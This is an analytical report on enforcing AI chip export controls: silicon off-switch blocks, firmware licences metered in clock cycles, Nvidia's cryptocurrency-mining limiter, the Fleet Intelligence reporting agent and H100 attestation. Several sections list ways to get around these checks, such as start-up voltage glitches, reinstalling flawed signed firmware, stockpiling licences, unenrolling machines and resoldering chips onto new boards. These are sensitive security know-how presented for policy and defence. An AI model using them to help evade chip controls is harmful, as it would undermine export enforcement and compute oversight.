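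For export enforcement, the differences matter more. Intel locked only optional features, so a customer had little reason to attack the lock in a laboratory. A one-time activation is also permanent, whereas Petrie's licences expire. Lenovo's instructions for moving features from a defective processor to its replacement include no step for turning them off in the old one. That hardly matters when the old processor is broken, but it would matter for a smuggled chip.

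Intel's On Demand program also drew complaints from buyers about paying extra for circuits that were already in the processor they owned. Ansari reports that RAND, an American research organization, called the program commercially viable. But Intel archived the supporting software on November 10, 2025, according to TechSpot, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* concluded that Intel had abandoned the program. So a manufacturer can ship locked silicon and unlock it later, but buyers may resist unless the law requires the lock or every competing chip has one.

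### How long the old chips last

Security blocks and memory limits cannot be added to a finished chip, so Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for new hardware to take over at the frontier applies to both. CNAS estimated a similar 5.5 to 8 years, including 4 years after development for enough chips to have the controls. If manufacturers started in December 2026, new hardware would take over between mid-2030 and late 2034 by Petrie and Aarne's estimate.

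Old chips lose importance sooner when total computing power grows faster. Epoch AI found that the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. If that continued, and every chip sold after a certain day had an off-switch, chips without one would provide 43 percent of the total after a year and 8 percent after three years. At 1.5-fold growth, they would still provide 30 percent after three years. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was still increasing about 2.5-fold a year, though more slowly than in 2023.

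The old chips can still do harm as their share falls. The 16,000 H100s in the example run can pass the EU's threshold in about three weeks, however many newer chips exist elsewhere. For a rule with a fixed threshold, the wait is therefore longer than Petrie and Aarne estimate, lasting until the old chips wear out or become too expensive to run. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes export enforcement, records of who owns each chip and inspections in the meantime.

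### Cryptography that nobody can update

Once the locked chips are in place, their signature checks are as permanent as the rest of the silicon. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name an algorithm or publish their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

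It is not publicly known whether ECDSA is affected. The post-quantum standards are meant to replace it, which is reason enough to worry about a circuit that can check nothing else. Anyone who learned to compute the private key from the public one could read the public key from any chip and sign licences for every block on every chip that uses it. Unlocking one more chip would then take almost no effort, and the 10,000 locks would protect no better than one. The authorizer could not respond by withdrawing ECDSA, because that would shut down only the owners who still asked for licences. A government that found such a weakness might also keep it secret, and Petrie counts secret knowledge of this kind among the abilities of a hostile state.

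The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on December 2 that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Otto (2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*) reported that the ability to change algorithms had become the real measure of readiness. A chip with a single hard-wired algorithm cannot make that change.

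Before the disclosure, Petrie had proposed putting several kinds of block on each chip, so that breaking one would leave the others working.

| Kind of block | What the lock relies on | What could open it |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA signature | The difficulty of computing the private key from the public key | A mathematical break or a large quantum computer |
| Post-quantum signature | A different mathematical problem | A break in that newer method |
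| AES-256, a standard cipher | A secret key in the block that the authorizer also holds | Reading out the key, or stealing the authorizer's copy |
| No cryptography | 10,000 secret bits in the block that the authorizer also holds | Reading out the bits, or collecting old licences |

If the four kinds had equal shares, a break in ECDSA would open 2,500 of the 10,000 blocks. The layout would have to put different kinds on every data path, since otherwise the attacker could run programs on the quarter of the chip that had opened. The secret-key blocks also hold secrets that an attacker could try to extract, a problem that Petrie's main design avoids. He would give each block its own secret, so that extracting one would not help with the others.

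The block without cryptography works like a long list of passwords. Its random number picks 50 of the 10,000 secret bits, and a valid licence must contain the correct values of all 50. Over five years of roughly monthly licences, an eavesdropper would learn at most half of the bits. A new request would then typically include 25 unknown bits, which would take about 2²⁵ guesses, or a year at one guess per second. That estimate is too high if the block issues a new random number after each failure, because some requests will contain mostly known bits. An attacker who makes one guess per request would need about 1.8 million attempts on average, or around six weeks at two seconds each. More secret bits would fix this but take up more chip area.

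Petrie also plans for a faulty random number generator. Some blocks could instead combine a fixed identity number with a counter that burns a tiny fuse for each licence. Five years of daily licences would take about 2,000 fuses. Burning a fuse requires a high voltage from outside the block, so an attacker who cuts off that supply might stop the counter and reuse an old licence.

Petrie gives no size for a post-quantum block, so the half-percent figure applies only to a chip that uses ECDSA throughout. Designers also have to choose the mix of signature methods before the chip is manufactured. If chips with these blocks reach data centers in 2030 and stay useful for four years, at least one of the chosen methods has to remain unbroken until 2034.

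## Licences checked by chip firmware

Firmware could add a licence check to chips that data centers already own, without the long wait for new silicon. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) set out to design the simplest version that a manufacturer could ship within a year. As in his off-switch paper, written more than a year later, the chip works only while it has permission, but a single firmware check replaces the thousands of circuits that the off-switch design puts on the die. Researchers call this offline licensing, because the chip can check its permission without a network connection.

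### The licence and the four steps

A licence is a small file that lists its licence number, the chip it is for, and how many clock cycles that chip may run. A regulator signs it. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, close to the normal speed of an H100, that licence lasts about 6.8 days.

The check would run on the small processors that manage the chip. A modern AI chip has several of these, for jobs such as setting its speed and voltage or protecting its keys. On recent Nvidia chips, one called the GPU System Processor does management work that the driver used to do. Customers' programs can't normally change the firmware on these processors. Petrie and Aarne add that an attacker has more trouble interfering with signals that stay within the die.

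Petrie's control flow has four steps:

1. When the chip starts, secure boot confirms that the firmware is genuine. The firmware then looks in the chip's permanent memory for an unused licence. It accepts one only if the licence names this chip, has a higher number than any licence used before, grants a sensible allowance (a negative one would fail) and carries a signature that fits the regulator's public key.
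2. If there is no such licence, the chip reports an error and does no calculations until one arrives.
3. If there is one, the firmware permanently records its number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter falls as clock cycles pass. At zero, the chip halts and the firmware returns to step 1.

Owners could store several licences at once so that work doesn't stop when one runs out. The check should barely slow the chip, since it mostly compares two numbers from time to time.

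O'Gara and colleagues list other things a chip could meter, including energy, multiplications and data moved to memory. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track time in use, a measure that is easy to write into a regulation. A chip probably also has several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering. A clock keeps running while the chip waits for data, but this didn't matter to Petrie because he only wanted to switch chips on or off.

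The regulator can still calculate a ceiling on FLOP from a count of cycles. An H100 running at peak speed performs about 6 × 10²⁰ operations on 16-bit numbers in 6.8 days, so a training run at the EU's threshold would use at least 17,000 of these licences. A cloud company's billing records give a similar ceiling, but only for that company's machines, whereas the regulator would have signed the licences for every chip, whoever owned it.

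### How long a licence should last

If the owner can rewrite the memory that records which licences have been used, one licence will work forever. Signing the record doesn't solve this, because the owner could copy the memory before using a licence and restore the copy afterwards. Petrie suggests recording used licences by burning fuses instead, as rollback protection does for firmware versions, but he guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of fuse bits to spare.

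Suppose a chip has 100 fuses and each licence burns one. For the fuses to last the chip's five-year life, each licence would have to cover at least 18 days, or 2.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles. Licences of 6.8 days would use up the fuses in under two years, and the chip could never accept another.

In Petrie's design, switching the chip off uses up fuses faster, because the unused part of the licence is lost and the next start burns another fuse. An owner who shuts a chip down once a month would start it 60 times in five years. Two licences a month would burn 120 fuses over that time, so each licence would have to last the whole month to keep the total at 60.

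Longer licences weaken the regulator's main power, which is to refuse the next licence. The 16,000 H100s in the example run pass the EU's threshold after about 21 days. With 18-day licences, the regulator would have one chance to stop the run before then, but if licences lasted a month it would have none once the run had begun.

Petrie also describes a version that needs no fuses. At each start, the regulator signs a fresh random number from the chip, as in the off-switch design, so the chip doesn't have to remember old licences. But every restart then requires an exchange of messages with the regulator, even at a site with no internet connection, and Petrie regards the extra complexity as a drawback.

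### What the H100 already has

Nvidia's product brief for the H100 describes a security component, the CEC, that checks the chip's firmware before letting it start, supports rollback protection and can revoke keys. Petrie infers that the H100 must have some memory that the owner can't rewrite, because rollback protection depends on it.

| Feature | Its use in licensing | Importance | Public information on the H100 |
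|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware and rollback protection | Keeps out firmware that lacks the check | High | Documented |
| Memory that the owner can't rewrite | Records used licences and the chip's identity | High | Implied, but the free space is unknown |
| Attestation of firmware version and used licences | Shows the regulator that the chip has updated | Medium | The chip can attest, but it is unclear whether its reports cover both |
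| Several independent meters | Reveals tampering with one of them | Medium | Likely, but not confirmed |
| Tamper evidence or tamper response | Reveals or defeats physical attacks | Medium | CNAS warns that an attacker with physical access can get past the chip's protections |

From this, Petrie estimated that a firmware-only proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. He called the estimate rough because the details of the chips are not public. He expected the work to be simpler than developing Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, which had to distinguish mining from other workloads. CNAS was less optimistic about on-chip controls in general, and thought developing and deploying them might take months at best and more likely years.

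No manufacturer has shown a prototype in public since then. In April 2026, Ansari still classed hardware-enforced licensing as a matter for research and development. Much of the work of building the firmware version would carry over to later chips that check licences in silicon, because Petrie designed the licences so that a regulator could issue the same files for either kind of check.

### Ways around the check

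| Weak point | Proposed defence | What the defence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An electrical disturbance at start-up makes the signature check misfire | Circuits that resist it, tamper-evident packaging, surprise inspections | Chips already built without those circuits |
| The manufacturer signs a release with a flaw | Outside testing, rewards for reporting flaws, a fix that raises the rollback counter | Chips that never install the fix |
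| Someone steals a signing key | Several regulators sign each licence | Theft of the manufacturer's own key |
| Owners save up licences | New licences only after attestation that the chip has used the old ones | Licences already issued |
| Owners never install the licensing firmware | Legal duty to update, or loss of warranty and easier export approval | Owners who have nothing to lose |

The start-up attack is the best known. Petrie thinks physical attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Those obstacles would stop a company with a few spare machines, but a smuggler with thousands of valuable chips might still find an attack worthwhile.

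A flawed firmware release is especially dangerous because an attacker needs only the file. Suppose version 8 has a flaw and version 9 fixes it. A chip that has installed version 9 and raised its version counter will reject version 8, but a chip that stopped at version 7 will accept it, because version 8 is newer and has a valid signature. Someone who owns thousands of such chips can install the flawed version on all of them years later, at almost no cost per chip. Petrie therefore wants researchers with no ties to the manufacturer to attack each release before it ships.

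Stockpiling is possible because Petrie's licence has no expiry date. An owner who has saved ten licences of 6.8 days can keep computing for 68 days after the regulator stops signing. An expiry date would prevent this only if the chip had a reliable source for the current date, and chips normally get the date from the server, which the owner controls. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among the requirements for their sealed unit.

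Petrie also considers attacks on the meter and on the halting mechanism. If two meters disagree, the firmware could throw away the rest of the licence. How well this would work depends on details that only the manufacturer knows.

Chips that never receive the firmware are the hardest gap to close. A factory can load it onto new chips and set the counter so that they reject older versions. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests a legal duty to update or, failing that, making the update a condition of the warranty or of favorable treatment in future export applications. A cloud company that buys new chips every year would probably comply. A smuggler has no warranty and files no export applications, so chips smuggled before the update would keep working. The update would still protect against later theft and resale, because a chip that its lawful owner had updated would stop working soon after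 it went missing.

### Who holds the keys

*Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes a way to govern AI agents, calls the licence signing key "the locus of governance authority". Whoever holds the key can stop the chips, as with the off-switch, but could also set conditions for a new licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a chip might have to report its activity or location, or show that it has kept within other limits, before it gets one.

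Petrie thinks chip manufacturers should probably not decide who gets a licence, since a company might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity. He would have the regulator decide on applications and sign the licences, and the manufacturer deliver them from its existing servers. Chip owners could apply through a website or by email.

Petrie would store the regulator's public key in the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature stops anyone else from changing it. But the manufacturer could sign an update that replaces the key or removes the licence check, and the chips would accept it. A regulator can therefore rely on the system only if it can compel the manufacturer to cooperate. The US government has that kind of influence over Nvidia, but most other governments don't.

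Keeping the regulator's key in firmware, rather than building it into the die, lets an update replace the key if it leaks or the signature method if it fails. But the start-up check that protects the firmware may still depend on a fixed method, and a break in that method would let attackers load their own firmware.

Several proposals would divide the power to sign licences. Petrie mentions requiring signatures from two thirds of an approved group of regulators. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests requiring them from all or a majority of a set of governments, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would allow either a national regulator or a treaty body to issue licences. Signing would be manageable because a million chips with 6.8-day licences need fewer than two signatures per second, compared with about 230,000 per second for the off-switch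 design with 10,000 blocks per chip.

Chips stop working without a valid licence, so the number of signatures a licence needs affects both how hard it is to forge and who can shut chips down. If six of nine governments had to sign, a thief would need six keys to forge a licence, which is much harder than stealing one, but any four governments could shut down every chip by refusing to sign. If all nine had to sign, any one government could do so. If one signature were enough, no government could cut off another, but any of them could license smuggled chips. That rule would suit an arms-control treaty, where each side wants protection from the others, but it could not enforce one country's export limits.

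Sharing control of the licence key also leaves the manufacturer in sole control of the key that signs the chip's firmware. Petrie and Aarne propose a separate unit whose updates would need approval from a set number of stakeholders. Applying that rule to the chip's own firmware would require the manufacturer to share control of its signing key, and outside auditors would find it hard to check what proprietary firmware does. Petrie and Aarne note that it may be possible to bypass the chip designer, because another company that makes a component of the accelerator could add a check to its own firmware. That company would then control the signing of updates to that firmware.

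### The H20 dispute

In 2025, a dispute over these powers broke out even though no manufacturer had adopted licensing. In April, the US blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with export limits, and in July it allowed them again. On July 31, about two weeks after that reversal, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who supposedly said Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

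The regulator also pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported in May that Representative Bill Foster wanted rules to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting. The resulting bill, the Chip Security Act, focuses on location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites one of the bill's clauses as evidence that it does not require a kill switch.

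Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor that would allow remote access or control. Days later, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a longer reply. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies him as a former US government cybersecurity official. Reber's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that Nvidia's chips should never have such controls because they would create single points of failure and invite hackers. It cites the Clipper Chip, a US encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government access through stored keys and in which researchers found serious flaws.

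Nvidia's denial doesn't contradict Petrie's proposal, because Petrie argues that a manufacturer could add a licence check through a signed update, and a chip without that update has no such check. Some of Nvidia's objections also don't apply to his design. In its post, Nvidia criticises controls that work without the user's knowledge or consent, but owners would know about Petrie's licences and have to apply for them. A licence key also can't decrypt anyone's data, unlike the Clipper Chip's keys.

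The objection that licensing creates a single point of failure is much stronger. A regulator that lost its key, suffered a long outage or came under political pressure could halt everyone's chips, including those used by hospitals and companies. Nvidia's firmware key already carries part of this risk, since anyone who stole it could sign malicious firmware. But today a chip keeps working if Nvidia fails to sign something.

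The dispute also weakens the commercial case for licensing. Petrie hoped manufacturers would adopt it so they could sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude, and CNAS proposed that the US government promise such market access in advance to companies that built in the security features. Both ideas depend on willing buyers, but by August 12, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. Suspicion of a kill switch was not necessarily the main reason, since Beijing may have wanted to promote Chinese chips anyway. Still, a government that objects to a possible kill switch is unlikely to welcome licensed chips, which openly have one.

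Nvidia's reply recommended software that customers control, but the company has since made some of its own software compulsory. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said that cloud companies outside the US that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for proving where each chip is (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. Earlier that month, Foster had said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him location tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*). Neither the new requirement nor the private remark commits Nvidia to making a chip that stops when its licence runs out.

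## Limits and reporting in drivers and host software

Nvidia has used software to keep one group of customers from using its chips at full speed. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up its scarce gaming cards. Miners earn coins by repeating a calculation called hashing, so a card's value to them depends on its hash rate, the number of hashes it computes per second. On February 18, Nvidia announced a limit for a new card, the RTX 3060, in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021). The card's driver would detect mining of Ethereum, then the second most valuable cryptocurrency, and cut the hash rate by about 50 percent.

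Nvidia offered miners a separate line of processors, called CMP, that could not produce graphics and so were no use to gamers. The limiter could therefore work without being unbreakable, as long as it made a gaming card a worse investment for miners than the alternatives.

### Three layers that checked one another

Nvidia tied the driver to the layers below it to keep owners from getting around the limit by swapping the driver. *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* reports that the company told PC Gamer that a "secure handshake" connected the driver, the chip and the card's BIOS (the firmware loaded at start-up), and that users could not remove the limit. Nvidia published little about how this worked. According to Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, it relied on signature checks for both the BIOS and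 the driver, which would stop someone from editing the limit out of either.

The GeForce RTX 3060 driver recognized Ethereum mining mainly from the calculation, because all Ethereum miners ran the same algorithm. It apparently also checked how the card was set up. *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) lists signs such as no attached monitor or only a narrow connection to the rest of the computer, both common when miners pack many cards into one machine.

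### How the limit failed

Nvidia caused the first failure about two weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale on February 25, when it released driver 470.05 to developers and members of Microsoft's test program for Windows. The driver accidentally contained internal code that removed the limit in some configurations. The websites HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase confirmed that the card now mined at full speed, which KitGuru's *Nvidia confirms it released a beta driver* put at around 48.5 MH/s.

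Nvidia withdrew the driver, but miners were already passing copies around. The card accepted those copies because Nvidia had signed them, and the driver had no expiry date. Smith pointed out that every earlier driver for the RTX 3060 had contained the limit, so miners had no older version to go back to. The damage was limited because some of the other checks still worked and the driver ran on Windows, while large mining companies preferred Linux.

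Nvidia responded with a fix on April 29. Cards shipped from mid-May would need driver 466.27 or later (which was newer than 470.05 despite its lower number). Smith's best guess was that Nvidia burned a fuse or two in the new chips so that they would reject the old BIOS. The new BIOS would then require a new driver, which would apply the limit. If so, Nvidia had extended rollback protection from the firmware to the driver. The fix covered only new cards, so anyone who already had an RTX 3060 could keep using 470.05.

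In May, Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the limit would extend to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, labelled Lite Hash Rate (LHR). Cards already sold kept their full mining speed. By August 15, less than three months after the labelled cards began shipping, the mining program NBMiner had raised their mining speed from 50 percent of normal to between 68 and 70 percent, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021).

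Hackers also tried to extort Nvidia into removing the limiter, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022). In late February 2022, a group called Lapsus$ said it had stolen more than a terabyte of Nvidia's data, including source code for drivers and firmware. On March 1 the group changed its terms and demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source. Nvidia confirmed the breach, and the limiter stayed in place.

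On May 7, 2022, the mining software company NiceHash announced that it had fully unlocked Nvidia's hash rate limiter on some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022). In a test for Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, the hash rate of an RTX 3080 Ti rose from 77 MH/s to between 108 and 110. Two newer cards had a third version of the limiter. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported that NiceHash had recovered 90 percent of their performance by May 19.

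The limiter lost its purpose when Ethereum stopped using mining on September 15, 2022. Nvidia removed it the following month in Windows driver 522.25 without mentioning the change in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). In a test for PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022), the driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti from 75 to 103 MH/s on Ethereum Classic, a currency with an algorithm nearly identical to Ethereum's. Both magazines' cards started at roughly 70 percent of full speed rather than 50, probably because ordinary mining programs had by then recovered some of the lost speed.

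### Why the owner has the advantage

A more careful company might have kept the limit working for longer, but the owner can still replace a driver, refuse an update or keep an old version for years. Petrie and Aarne conclude that software can help verify how a chip has been used but cannot enforce a limit on it. Even a trusted execution environment doesn't stop the owner from running a different program without the limit.

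Old driver versions are a lasting problem because they keep working without anyone's approval. When NiceHash broke the limiter, Tom's Hardware noted that owners of most affected cards could stay on their current drivers, whatever Nvidia did next. Nvidia could have blocked those drivers only by having the firmware reject them, as it apparently did for new cards in 2021. In that arrangement, the driver applies the limit, but enforcement depends on the fuses and firmware.

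A limit in a library would be weaker still, because it would not affect software that doesn't use the library. If Nvidia slowed down its matrix multiplication routines, a skilled programmer could write her own. Companies do this kind of work when enough is at stake. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek, for example, programmed the traffic between its chips at a lower level than Nvidia's usual tools.

Nvidia publishes the source code for the part of its Linux driver that runs in the operating system's core, and its *DEB Installation* instructions specify this open version for some servers with Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's. Anyone can change and rebuild this code, and so could remove a limit written into it.

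Signed firmware is harder to get around. Nouveau, a driver that volunteers wrote for Nvidia cards without the company's code, ran many newer cards well below full speed for years because only firmware signed by Nvidia could raise their clock rate. Nvidia's open driver also depends on signed firmware, which runs on the GPU System Processor, and a limit placed there would still apply if someone changed the driver.

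### Miners and data centers

The mining limiter is the best-documented test of a restriction at this layer, but the hobby miners who tried to bypass it risked unusually little. They faced no inspections and had no export licences to lose. Their main risk was downloading malware, which one supposed unlocking tool turned out to be. They also had a financial incentive. Smith estimated in March 2021 that an RTX 3060 without the limit could earn around $5 a day in profit, so the limit cost its owner about $2.50 a day, or about $900 a year if prices held.

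A data center operator has much more to gain from removing a speed limit. Halving the speed of 16,000 H100s is equivalent to losing 8,000 of them, worth $240 million at $30,000 each. But a cloud company would have to change the driver on some 2,000 servers, where its own staff could notice, and a regulator might compare its records with its power bill. If the company were caught, it could lose its next shipment of chips, and fear of that would do more than the software itself to keep the limit in place.

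AI developers also have more reason than miners to keep their software up to date. A miner's program did the same job every day and needed nothing new from Nvidia, while a developer usually wants the latest driver to get support for new chips, faster routines and security fixes. Each update gives the manufacturer a chance to repair a broken limit.

In other ways, the miners were easier to deal with than a developer hiding a training run would be. They announced every success, and journalists tested the results within days, so Nvidia knew which cards had lost the limit and by how much. The developer would keep a bypass secret, and from outside, the removed limit would look the same as one that still worked.

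Recognizing the forbidden work would also be harder. Ethereum mining used one fixed algorithm, and other currencies with different algorithms ran at full speed on the limited cards. Training and running a model both consist largely of matrix multiplications. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, one of the best available, wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work as training. A limiter that halved the speed of everything it flagged would make other work take about 3 percent longer overall, more than the 1 to 2 percent that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would tolerate in ordinary circumstances.

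Nvidia also had sole control of the limit. It chose which cards to restrict, shipped a driver that accidentally lifted the restriction, and later shipped one that lifted it deliberately. Both drivers were genuine, so a regulator would need outside tests of each new driver before its release, as Petrie proposes for licensing firmware.

### Reporting with Fleet Intelligence

Reporting is easier to do in software than enforcing limits, because the software doesn't have to override the owner. The main example is Fleet Intelligence, a tool that Nvidia now requires of some cloud companies. Nvidia first presented it as an optional service for monitoring the health of a company's chips. It became generally available in May 2026, at no charge to owners of data-center chips, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

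The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server and sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. The agent is read-only, so it cannot change the server's settings. Its source code is open, so customers can check what it sends. Nvidia's *Usage* guide says the agent should need less than 1 percent of the server's CPU and less than 500 megabytes of memory.

The agent can also check integrity through remote attestation, but only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Nvidia's service compares the chip's signed report with values the company recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The agent also runs on H100s, and Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes list support for older chips such as the A100, but these chips get no integrity check.

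| Question about a customer | What the agent supplies | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips does it run? | A list of enrolled machines | Which machines the customer enrolled |
| Are the chips genuine, with approved firmware? | A daily pass or fail, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin only | A certificate in the chip |
| How hard are they working? | Use, power and memory readings, sent every minute by default | Software on the customer's server |
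| Where are they? | The name of a zone | A label that the customer enters |

Only the firmware check depends on something the customer would find hard to change. The other readings would still help a developer that wanted to prove its honesty. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, so it would still hold a record of the whole 90-day run when that run ended. Since version 1.5, a customer can also request a PDF inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia.

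That signature shows that Nvidia issued the report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the readings were accurate when they left the server. An auditor would want to compare them with the cloud company's bills and the site's power meter, because falsifying all three so that they match is much harder than editing one.

A customer can choose not to install the agent, or can unenroll a machine with a single command. Only enrolled machines appear in the service, so a normal-looking dashboard gives no information about chips in other machines. Nvidia's *Configuration* guide also lists settings that turn off the integrity check or leave power and usage readings out of the reports. These options make sense in a maintenance tool, since some customers will want to send Nvidia as little data as possible.

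A missing report can still be informative if someone knows which chips should be reporting, and Nvidia can compare the reports with its sales records. If a cloud company covered by Nvidia's new rule bought 16,000 chips and only 15,000 report, Nvidia can ask about the other 1,000. Some will be under repair, and some may be at sites with no internet connection. The agent has no power over the chips, so Nvidia would have to follow up by other means, such as asking for an inspection or holding back the next order.

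In the Malaysian case that CNAS describes, a rule like this might have revealed the smuggling sooner. The 2,400 chips would have stopped reporting when the front company unplugged them for shipping, and would not have resumed unless the new owner enrolled them again under the old zone label. To rule that out, Nvidia would need evidence of location that doesn't come from the customer, such as the time a signal takes to travel between the chip and a server at a known place.

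## Proving what a server is running: Nvidia's confidential computing

Fleet Intelligence's integrity check is hard for a customer to fake because it uses the technology behind confidential computing, Nvidia's version of a trusted execution environment. A company that rents protected machines can request a remote attestation from them before sending them any data or models.

A regulator could use the same evidence to learn what a developer's servers are running. A cloud customer chooses the software and wants the evidence to be correct. A developer that is breaking a rule also chooses the software, but wants to mislead the regulator about it.

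### From the fused key to the verdict

Nvidia publishes few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process on the H100 by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip. One attestation goes through these steps:

1. In the factory, Nvidia burns a private key into the chip's fuses. It also signs a certificate, a statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip. Only one small security processor on the chip can use the private key.
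2. At start-up, the chip checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware of its first security processor, which then checks the firmware of the next processor in line. The driver supplies some of this firmware, but the chip won't run it without a valid signature.
3. The chip combines a fused secret with fingerprints of the loaded firmware to compute a second key, the attestation key. The fused key signs a certificate for it.
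4. A program called the verifier collects five certificates that lead from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, in case the driver supplied a false one, and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the others.
5. The chip sends a report signed with the attestation key. It contains 64 measurements, which are fingerprints of firmware and settings.
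6. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads Nvidia's signed list of expected fingerprints for those versions, and compares the two. One mismatch means that the chip fails.

If everything matches, the customer can mark the chip as ready for work. Old firmware with a known flaw can still match, so a verifier who wants recent firmware must set a minimum version or rely on Nvidia to withdraw the old lists.

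The chip's report does not cover the program that sends the chip work, which runs on the server's ordinary processor, the CPU. The operator could normally replace any software there, so Nvidia requires an Intel or AMD CPU with its own protected environment. The CPU sets up a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory it encrypts with a key that the operator's software never receives. The CPU also signs a report containing a fingerprint of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. Nvidia's driver runs inside the virtual machine and agrees on secret keys with the AI chip, so the traffic between them crosses the server encrypted.

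An outside verifier needs reports from both the chip and the CPU. The chip's report shows only that a genuine H100 with approved firmware responded, not which program is using it. The CPU's report shows that the virtual machine started with the expected software, including the software that communicates with the chip. Nvidia runs a remote service that checks both reports together, according to its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026).

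With confidential mode on, Gu and colleagues also scanned the roughly 4.2 million addresses through which the host can read the chip's control settings. Of these, 1,042 still returned a value, and Nvidia hasn't published what most of those settings do. Messages between the driver and the chip had encrypted contents but readable headers. An operator could use the headers to follow the sequence of commands and perhaps reorder or repeat some. The researchers reported these problems to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the headers.

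### What the board contributes

The H100's CEC is a security controller outside the die. Gu and colleagues identify it as Microchip's CEC1736. It checks the firmware of the H100's first security processor, and the H100's own permanent start-up code checks the same firmware again. An Nvidia engineer describing the start-up order listed the controller as "if present", so the H100 can apparently start without it.

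This matters if someone moves the chip. A thief who takes a whole plug-in card also takes whatever controller is mounted on it. But if a workshop removes the bare chip and solders it to a new board, the external controller and the second check stay behind. The fused key and start-up code go with the chip, so it can still attest and will still reject unsigned firmware.

Anything stored on the old board is lost as well. That could include a firmware version counter or, if a manufacturer ever adopted licensing, the record of used licences. The setting that turns on confidential mode is in a memory chip outside the die, so the new board could start with it off. The workshop would also control the new board's power supply, which makes voltage glitches easier to attempt.

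The chip's report identifies the chip but not the server it is in. A verifier could detect that a chip had been moved to another server by keeping a list of which chips and CPUs report together, but only if the new owner requests an attestation from the chip.

Server boards usually carry another small computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own network connection, which lets technicians switch the server on and off, update firmware and view the screen remotely. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), Nvidia's own description of the system, warns that this access could be catastrophic in the wrong hands. In confidential mode, the AI chip blocks the paths the BMC could use to reach a customer's data and lets it see only basic health readings.

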